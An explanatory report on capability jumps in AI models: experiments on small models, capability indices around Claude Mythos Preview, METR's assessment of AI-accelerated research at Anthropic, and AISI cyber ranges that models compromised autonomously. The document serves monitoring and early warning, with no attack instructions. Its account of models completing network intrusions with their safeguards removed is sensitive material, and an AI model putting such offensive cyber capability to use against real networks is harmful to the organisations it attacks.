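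Much of this split reflected whether a copy had learned the answer format. With the 10% mixture, a larger Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around or above chance. But it went through the training data five times and the smaller model only twice, so size may not explain the whole difference.

A third experiment did train models from scratch, on a grammar task. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a model has to move the main verb's "does" to the front, not the first auxiliary, "doesn't". The training questions fitted both rules. Three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, applying neither consistently. Most of the six-layer models, trained from 80 random seeds, scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned to apply the wrong rule consistently.

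### Attention patterns in Pythia

Zhao and colleagues compared finished models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when an ability appears within one training run. The study used Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size.

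One task was to repeat a string of numbers that the model had just seen. All ten seeds learned it at 160 and 410 million parameters, while some seeds at smaller sizes never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds at the same model size.

The probability of the correct next number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Later checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the rise took less than 1% of training. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this, because a probability is continuous and the answer was a single token.

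The rise coincided with changes in attention. Most language models are transformers, which contain many attention heads. Each head determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. Before the rise, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and another on the number to be copied.

To test whether these patterns caused the ability, Baherwani and colleagues transplanted them:

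1. They took the first checkpoint that solved the task and the one just before it.
2. They ran the same prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded where each head directed its attention.
3. They forced these patterns on the earlier checkpoint, one head at a time, and measured how much each raised the probability of the right answer.
4. They transplanted the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together.

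The earlier checkpoint could then do most of what the later one could. The same was true of three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence received something. Transplanting fewer heads worked less well, so the ability depended on several of them.

This is good evidence that the earlier model already had most of the other components it needed. It is less clear how far each transplant generalises, because the researchers chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt used to show the result. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of influential heads for two prompts of the same task overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% expected by chance. The models also suddenly became able to handle different prompts at different points in training, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually than the result for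 any one of them.

The researchers also built artificial tasks for which they knew the right pattern. In one, each output bit depended on 3 of 16 input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the model learned which inputs one output depended on. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right inputs, the model learned smoothly and almost immediately. In another task, models with long inputs made no progress in 10,000 steps, but with the same kind of help they began to improve after about 100 steps. The difficulty was in finding the relevant information among many irrelevant tokens.

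### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

If models learn in jumps, it may seem odd that their overall loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model learns many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. They assume that the k-th most useful skill is needed with a frequency

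p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

so that a few skills are needed constantly and a great many only rarely. After the model has learned n skills, the remaining loss comes from predictions that need one of the others. Adding up their frequencies gives

L(n) − L_∞ ∝ n^−α

where L_∞ is the loss that would remain if the model had learned every skill. This is a smooth curve of the kind that researchers observe. With α = 0.4, a model that has learned 100 skills reduces its remaining loss by only about 0.4% when it learns the next one. The average hides the jump in the same way that Claude Code's overall success rate would hide a fault affecting a fraction of its traffic.

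Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 small puzzles, some much more common in the training data than others. Average loss fell smoothly as the networks grew or trained on more data. But the loss on each puzzle stayed high until a certain point and then dropped, generally earlier for the more common puzzles.

The pattern was less clear in real text. In Pythia models with up to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on some tokens fell sharply at one model size, but most tokens improved at several sizes. The theory can explain this if predicting most tokens takes several skills, though gradual learning of a single skill might look the same. Conversely, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) argues that a jump on a whole task may reflect one reusable skill or several partial ones. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts the effect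 of model size but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training.

Later work supports the broader idea that averages hide jumps. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) developed a method called POLCA that groups training examples whose losses change together. Using it on models trained on arithmetic and English text, they found breakthroughs that the overall loss curve didn't show.

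### From small models to public releases

These experiments leave much doubt about whether frontier systems behave the same way. Baherwani and colleagues studied models with fewer than a billion parameters and abilities such as copying a string, and they call it an open question whether their findings apply to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. The Qwen experiment used a real language model but randomised only its last layers. No developer could afford to train its largest model 80 times to test whether the results hold.

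In these experiments, larger models usually learned a given task more reliably, so chance probably matters little for a frontier model's elementary abilities. It could still matter for tasks at the limit of that model's ability, as it did for copying numbers in a model with 14 million parameters. But harder abilities may depend on so many skills that the effects of chance average out.

An ability that draws on many skills should grow gradually if each skill helps a little by itself. Writing an essay is closer to this case. If a task needs all the skills, as breaking into a well-defended network more nearly does, the ability appears only when the model acquires the last one, so progress can look sudden, as it can with all-or-nothing scoring.

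Jumps between public releases can happen without sudden learning. Suppose a company's models improve by two points a month on some test. If it releases a model every three months, outsiders see steps of six points. If the next release takes nine months, they see a step of 18 points and may call it a breakthrough, although the company saw steady improvement in its own monthly tests. Plotting scores by date instead of by release removes this illusion. Capability indices, which combine many benchmarks into one score, are usually plotted that way.

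A release can also combine a larger model with new training methods and better tools. Each may raise a score moderately, and together they can raise it well above the earlier trend. That is a capability jump by the definition used here, and it matters for safety even if the model, methods and tools each improved smoothly. Conversely, a model may suddenly learn one dangerous skill without a noticeable change in its average score.

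### Signs that may come earlier

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists real-time indicators of rapid capability gains among the things researchers still lack. The experiments on small models suggest some indicators that developers could try.

The easiest way to check whether an ability appeared suddenly is to track a continuous score alongside the pass rate. For a short answer, this can be the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. For a long task, it can be the share of stages completed. If the model nearly always fails a task, many repeated attempts can reveal an occasional success, just as they can reveal a rare harmful answer. Partial credit can also mislead, since a model may complete nine easy stages out of ten and make no progress on the hard one.

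Another option is to train a copy of the model briefly on the task. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Snell and others in which this brought out some abilities in smaller models than usual. An ability that appears after a little training was probably already close to appearing, much like the abilities that Baherwani and colleagues made appear earlier by transplanting attention patterns. This test is also realistic, because anyone with an open model can do the same.

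Testing a model during training lets developers notice new abilities sooner. If a developer tests ten evenly spaced checkpoints, an ability that appears abruptly goes unnoticed for an average of 5% of the run. When a finished model has an unexpected ability, developers can also test saved checkpoints to find out when it arose. Baherwani and colleagues tested the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. This takes about eight tests instead of 154, but it works only if the model keeps each ability it learns, which they found to be true of theirs.

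Developers often train small models before a large one, and they can afford to repeat the small runs with several random seeds. If a small model has a 30% chance of learning a task, a single run will miss the ability 70% of the time, while five runs will all miss it 17% of the time. Developers should record each run's score separately, because an average of 40% could mean that all five runs were mediocre or that two mastered the task and three failed.

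Measurements of a model's internals may change before its answers do. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes an attempt to predict when an ability will appear in a training run by watching for an internal circuit that forms first. When the circuit formed correlated at 0.977 with when the ability appeared, and it gave a median warning of 975 steps. A rule based on the loss was equally well correlated but gave only 50 steps of warning. To measure false alarms, the study also included runs in which the training data or the model's design prevented the ability from developing.

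This approach requires knowing which circuit to watch, and researchers have identified such circuits mainly for simple abilities. POLCA doesn't require this knowledge, since it searches for any group of examples on which the model has suddenly improved. A developer could use it to decide which abilities to test at the next checkpoint, though someone would still have to work out what the examples in each group have in common.

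## Capability indices and the jump at Claude Mythos Preview

To judge whether a new release is a jump in capability, researchers need to score models from different years on the same scale. No single benchmark works for long enough, because old models fail nearly every question on a hard test and new models get nearly every question right on an easy one. Capability indices avoid this problem by combining many benchmarks. In April 2026, Anthropic used such an index on Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners, and found that the model scored well above the trend set by the company's earlier models.

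### From test results to one score

Capability indices borrow item response theory from educational testing, where candidates often sit different versions of an exam. The theory gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The number a, called discrimination, sets how steeply the probability rises around that point. Take three made-up questions:

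| Ability θ | Easy (a = 1, b = −1) | Hard (a = 1, b = 2) | Highly discriminating (a = 3, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 12% | 5% |
| 1 | 88% | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| 3 | 98% | 73% | 99.8% |

Using only the results, a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that fit them best. A model that took only hard questions and got half right has an ability of 2, while one that took only easy questions and got 88% right has an ability of 1. The method can therefore compare models that have no questions in common, as long as enough other models took both hard and easy questions.

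A capability index works badly when the tests are too easy for the model. Suppose a model scores 97% on 100 easy questions, and luck could have moved the score by two points either way. Its ability could be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.6. If it scored 50% on 100 hard questions, the same two-point margin would put its ability between 1.9 and 2.1.

The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It treats each benchmark as a single question and sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. GPT-5.2 scored 152, which is within that interval, so the two models' scores are hard to distinguish.

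METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability in more concrete units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR timed people with relevant expertise on each task. To find a model's horizon, it fits an S-shaped curve like the one above, using the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty, and finds the task length at which the model's success rate is 50%.

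*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, or roughly ten and a half doublings. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the test tasks of that length, and most real work is less tidy than a test, so the figure does not mean that the model can replace a person for 12 hours.

### Epoch's study of acceleration

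Epoch AI had already found that the best score on its index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, tested for acceleration more carefully on four metrics.

| Metric | What it covers | Did progress speed up? |
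|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks | Yes |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | Length of tasks | Yes |
| Combined mathematics index | Several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Writing machine-learning code in five attempts, without tools | No |

For each metric, Epoch tried eight curves. The slowest-growing was a single straight line. Others bent upwards by varying amounts, and the fastest-growing, a hyperbola, reached infinity on a definite date. One used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models.

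A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch scored the curves on data it had not used to fit them. For its own index, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's forecast error over the next six months. It then added one more model and repeated the process. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that a run of frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

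On the three metrics where progress sped up, the two separate lines forecast best. Reasoning models started above the old line and then improved two to three times as fast. But several of the upward-bending curves forecast nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. The two-line fit also benefited somewhat from hindsight, since everyone knew by 2026 to split the data at reasoning models.

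WeirdML may not have shown the acceleration because developers had not trained their models for its restrictive conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend harder to detect.

Epoch warns that the other three metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects, which makes it easy to improve models at them by reinforcement learning, and developers have deliberately targeted both. Progress in law or management may not have sped up as much. The three metrics also overlap because Epoch's general index includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks, so they are not independent evidence.

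### How far Mythos Preview stood above the trend

Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. To look for acceleration, Anthropic takes each of its own models at its best setting and keeps only those that beat all their predecessors. It then picks a model as the breakpoint, fits one straight line before it and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

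For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.28. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

The spread is mostly arithmetic. If the old trend gains s points a year and the newest model lies d points above it, a line drawn to that model from a point on the trend T years earlier gives

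slope ratio = 1 + d / (s × T)

With s = 14 and d = 6, the ratio is 3.6 if the break is two months earlier, 1.9 if it is six months earlier, and 1.4 if it is a year earlier, even though the model and its score are the same. A headline such as "progress has quadrupled" would therefore depend more on the breakpoint than on the model.

A model's distance above the old trend line is a steadier measure. Anthropic reported it in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out on 16 April. A line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which puts it about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the line, which is within the margin of error. Because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, it did not count as a frontier model and did not change the slope ratio.

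In April, the data were consistent with at least three possibilities, which only later models could distinguish. Mythos Preview could have been an outlier, in which case later models would fall back to the old trend line. It could have been a one-off step, with later models staying about 5.8 points above the line. Or the pace of improvement could have doubled, which would put Anthropic's best model 12.6 points above the line six months later (5.8 plus another half-year's normal gain of 6.8).

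Something similar happened in September 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 135 on Epoch's index. That was about three points above the previous record of 132, but the confidence interval, 129.7 to 139.7, included the old record. In December o1 scored 142, with a lower bound of 139.9, which removed most of the doubt. A monitoring team that sees one high score should probably test the next few models sooner than planned, but not announce a new trend yet.

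The score was also uncertain. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, as with the 97% score described above. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and got wide error bars for this model. It also removed whole families of benchmarks and recalculated what the trend would have looked like at each earlier release. The upward bend remained in these checks, but its size varied a lot.

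### What may have lifted the score

The simplest explanation for the jump is the model's size. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi attributed it to Mythos Preview being larger than the Opus models, and cited Opus 4.7's return to the trend line as support. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also points to an unusually large increase in computing power. If this is right, the jump was a one-off that a company can repeat only by building a still larger model.

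Anthropic said better methods explained the jump. It said it could attribute the gains it had identified to human research, and that the people involved had confirmed in interviews that AI gave them little help. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to back up in public, because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail.

AI help with research would be the most worrying cause of the jump, since better models could then speed up work on their successors. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the model could hardly have helped to build itself, and earlier models were weaker. Faster individual work also does less to speed up overall progress, because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take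 a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one its staff reported.

The company also followed up on early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution turned out to be real, but smaller or of a different kind than it first appeared. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

The choice of benchmarks could also have inflated the score. Anthropic called this its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to what Mythos Preview does well. If a company trains on tasks resembling its internal benchmarks, its index will also rise faster than its models' general usefulness.

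This can't be the full explanation, because the model also did well on material it could not have practised. Outside researchers gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. That is only one problem, and an unusually easy one to check. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a separate index and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws.

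These explanations are compatible, and April's jump seems most likely to have come from a larger model trained with better methods. The case against AI help as an explanation is reasonable for that model but relies heavily on private interviews.

### Whether a point always means the same thing

A slope ratio assumes that each point on the index represents the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has such a scale. A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but a one-point rise in a benchmark score may reflect a trivial or huge gain in real ability. On this view, an index can show that one model is better than another but not that progress has doubled.

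Whether progress on METR's time horizon is accelerating depends on which axis the researcher prefers. On the usual logarithmic axis, going from 30 seconds to one minute is the same distance as going from 6 hours to 12. A model series that doubles its horizon every six months therefore makes a straight line on this axis but curves steeply upward on a linear one.

In item response theory, a fixed increase in θ always multiplies the odds of a right answer on a given question by the same amount. This makes the unit consistent, but not proportional to economic value or danger. Moving from a 1% to a 2% success rate on a cyberattack roughly doubles the odds, as does moving from 50% to 67%, but a defender may care far more about one of these changes than the other.

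Lewis's objection weakens precise claims such as "1.9 times as fast" more than the observation that a model scored above the forecast. Rescaling the scores without changing their order would still leave Mythos Preview above the value forecast from the earlier trend, but fitting the trend on a different scale can change the forecast. Agreement between several metrics adds only limited support, because Epoch's index and METR's time horizon both use S-shaped curves and logarithms.

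### From April to November 2026

For several months, the jump at Mythos Preview looked more like a one-off step than the start of a new trend. In its system card for Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, Anthropic (2026) said that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. When Opus 5 followed in July, Anthropic judged its ability to do AI research comparable to that of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

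Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased system called Model 2. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored only 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5, a smaller gain than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but did much better on a test of whether it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Thezvi suspects that the index understated Model 2's ability because Anthropic built it for internal work and did not give it a full range of general skills.

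The best evidence on what happened next comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. It had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and about 15 interviews with staff. The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

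That judgment draws partly on the AECI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Three of these had finished training since July, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

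The jump therefore lasted, and the pace after it was probably faster than before. By the formula above, a single step of 5.8 points spread over a year would raise the average rate to 1 + 5.8/13.6, or about 1.4 times the old one. METR's estimate is well above 1.4, but the bottom of its confidence interval is close enough that a large step followed by modest acceleration remains possible. Thezvi likewise argues from the graph that the public models alone fit a step at Mythos Preview with no change in pace afterwards, but that the unreleased models do not.

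Epoch's public index, which covers all companies, is less decisive. Its best score rose from 142 in December 2024 to 154 in November 2025, then reached 173 later in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*. That gain of 19 points in about a year is roughly one and a half times the earlier rate, but the earlier rate plus a single six-point jump would give nearly the same total. Epoch also re-estimates its scores as it adds results, so comparisons between editions are rough.

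In April, an outside monitor tracking only Anthropic's generally available models would have seen Opus 4.7 on the old trend line and reported no change. In the autumn, the evidence for a faster pace came from models that Anthropic had not released. Early warning of a capability jump therefore requires scores for internal models, dated by when training finished rather than when customers got access.

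### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This makes model size a poor explanation for a whole year of faster progress. Size could still have caused April's jump, because a company whose computing power grows steadily can put an unusually large share of it into one model.

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stresses that this share is very uncertain. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Its estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's account, which attributes the jump at Mythos Preview mostly to human research, if AI's contribution grew quickly over the following months. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and seldom made fully autonomous contributions.

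In informal polls in October, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. The estimate still fits fairly well with Anthropic's earlier reasoning. If a 40-fold productivity gain doubles the pace of progress, and multiplying productivity by a given amount always multiplies that pace by the same factor, then a 4-fold gain multiplies it by about 1.3 and a 12-fold gain by about 1.6. METR's figures give a similar result, since 80% of the extra 0.9 in a ratio of 1.9 is about 0.7.

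METR lists reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. Like Epoch's metrics, the AECI favours tasks that computers can check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 17 points a year instead of 13.6, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.5. On the other hand, further automation could make progress faster still, and METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent this within 12 months. It had little confidence in its judgment about bottlenecks, which had changed several times during the assessment.

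Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify but said the details could help other companies go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

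The assessment also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

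A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses one as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. An index with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot settle whether a company has passed 2.0, so the decision depends on how the company handles that uncertainty.

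## From no success to success in every run on a simulated company network

A capability index averages many tests, so a small rise in it can hide a model's first success at one dangerous task, such as taking over a company's computer network without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures progress towards that task on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Before April 2026 no model had solved any of AISI's ranges. On 1 December AISI reported that two models had solved its hardest range in every run they finished.

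### How AISI scores a range

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the ranges AISI used up to the summer of 2026. Experts build a network and arrange weaknesses in it as a sequence of steps, and the attacker starts with some access. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

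AISI reports the number of attempts in which the model completes the whole attack and, to account for partial progress, the average number of steps it completes. AISI plots the steps against the tokens used, because models usually get further when they can work for longer. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

A step is a rough unit, since some steps are probably much harder than others. If all 32 were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would complete the whole range in about 22% of attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but completed none of its ten attempts. Under these assumptions, the chance of that is only about 9%, which is weak evidence that a few hard steps were holding it back.

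The reason a model stops can also be unclear. The open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

### The first completions

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. It did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network rather than the industrial part. Neither range had active defenders or penalised models for setting off security alerts.

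A few weeks later AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two models on The Last Ones, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had also given the newer checkpoint to its partners. Anyone relying on the first test would therefore have had outdated results, even though the model's name had not changed.

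### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build and simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The goal is to obtain an administrator's credential for the research part of the network. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no planted route to the goal. NCSC reviewers had found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

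AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares three OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
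| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI left a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra out of the count because an infrastructure problem stopped it. Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model never fails, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

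AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It also raised its general forecasts of cyber progress throughout the year, but progress still exceeded them (CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*).

### Conditions that limit the result

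The most important limit is that Zero Energy had automated protection software on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. A run that takes 15 hours would give a competent team a lot of time to do so. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with ChatGPT.

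A setup error also made the task easier. It gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. AISI described this as "a position of assumed compromise". The result therefore shows what the models can do once inside a network, and is much weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. The error matters less for the comparison between models if GPT-5.6 Sol ran on the same version of the network, because it then had the same extra access and still failed. AISI plans to test both starting positions separately in the next version.

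The network was also small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked recent security patches. One of Windows' standard protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Other conditions probably made the models look weaker than they are. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". Larger budgets, better software around the model or a human guide could improve the results.

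Peter Haigh, a senior technical official at the NCSC, thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British organisations on their own. But he said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*).

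### What rose before the first full success

On Zero Energy alone, the change took about two months, the time between the releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. But AISI said models solved the range the first time it was used, so there are no earlier scores to check for a trend. The record leading up to April, when a model first completed The Last Ones, is more informative.

| Measure | Before the first full completion | From April 2026 |
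|---|---|---|
| Full completions of The Last Ones | None | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 |
| Average steps on The Last Ones | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Success on separate expert-level tasks | None until 2025, then a first success | 73% |
| Doubling time for length of cyber tasks | 8 months, then 4.7 months | Recent models above both trends |

Every measure except full completions had moved before April, and success on easier tasks had risen even earlier. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, success on apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with one to three years' experience, rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Success on these short, self-contained problems does not show that a model can carry out a long attack, but the rise shows that the skills an attack requires were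 improving well before any model could combine them.

The doubling times come from AISI's version of the time horizon, which uses an 80% success rate and limits the model to 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. The faster estimate was a useful warning, but AISI didn't publish it until May, after the first completions.

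The trend was a poor guide to dates. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes. An expert would need 20 hours for The Last Ones, which is 75 times as long. Reaching that horizon would take just over six doublings, or about 29 months at the February rate, but Mythos Preview completed the range about six months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. This comparison somewhat overstates the trend's error, because Mythos Preview succeeded in only 30% of attempts and could use 40 times as many tokens. Still, the 80% horizon is too strict a measure for planning a defence, because defenders need to know when an attack could first succeed.

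By then this measure was also close to its ceiling. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more in every attempt, even with the token limit, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six in every attempt. AISI could no longer tell how far their horizons extended, which may be one reason why Zero Energy was solved so much sooner than AISI expected.

### How the token limit changes the answer

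A token limit makes old and new models easier to compare, but it can also make a model fail a task it would otherwise complete. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Even the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, probably used more than 20 million. With a limit of 2.5 million, AISI would almost certainly have recorded no successes.

Newer models benefit more from a large budget, so the budget limit affects how fast models appear to improve as well as their measured ability. AISI found that both changed when it raised the limit. A tester can keep the low limit for tracking the long-term trend and also give each new model a few attempts with a much higher limit. If the gap between the two results widens from one model to the next, the low-limit trend is understating progress.

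### Tests that give earlier notice

The success rate on a single pass-or-fail range can stay at zero until shortly before it reaches nearly 100%. The S-shaped curve used for capability indices illustrates this for five hypothetical ranges with difficulties from 1 to 5, each with a high discrimination of 4.

| Model's ability | Success on the range of difficulty 3 | Average success on all five |
|---|---|---|
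| 1 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 30% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 70% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 90% |

If ability rises by one point every three months, the success rate on the single range goes from 2% to 98% in six months. At 2%, ten attempts would all fail 83% of the time. The average success rate over five ranges rises by 20 percentage points at every stage, so progress would have looked steady from the beginning.

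Real results for the same OpenAI models show a similar contrast. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, has a set of 226 challenges on real systems, grouped by predicted difficulty. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). This is still a large improvement between two releases, so the jump on Zero Energy was not purely an artifact of its scoring. But Sol scored well above zero, and Astra's score left plenty of room to measure improvement in its successors.

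Partial success on a range can also be an early warning. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) tested AI systems on 15 web applications and eight simulated company networks. The systems completed a meaningful share of the tasks but could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra came out three months later. The paper could not have predicted that date, but a defender who read it had more reason to prepare than one who knew only that a full attack had failed.

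Zero Energy is harder to score this way because it has no planted route, and so no ready-made list of steps. AISI could define milestones by what the model has gained, such as control of one part of the network, whichever route it took. Once models succeed reliably, time and cost can show differences that the pass rate doesn't. Both Astra models succeeded in every run, but the newer one was nearly three times as fast.

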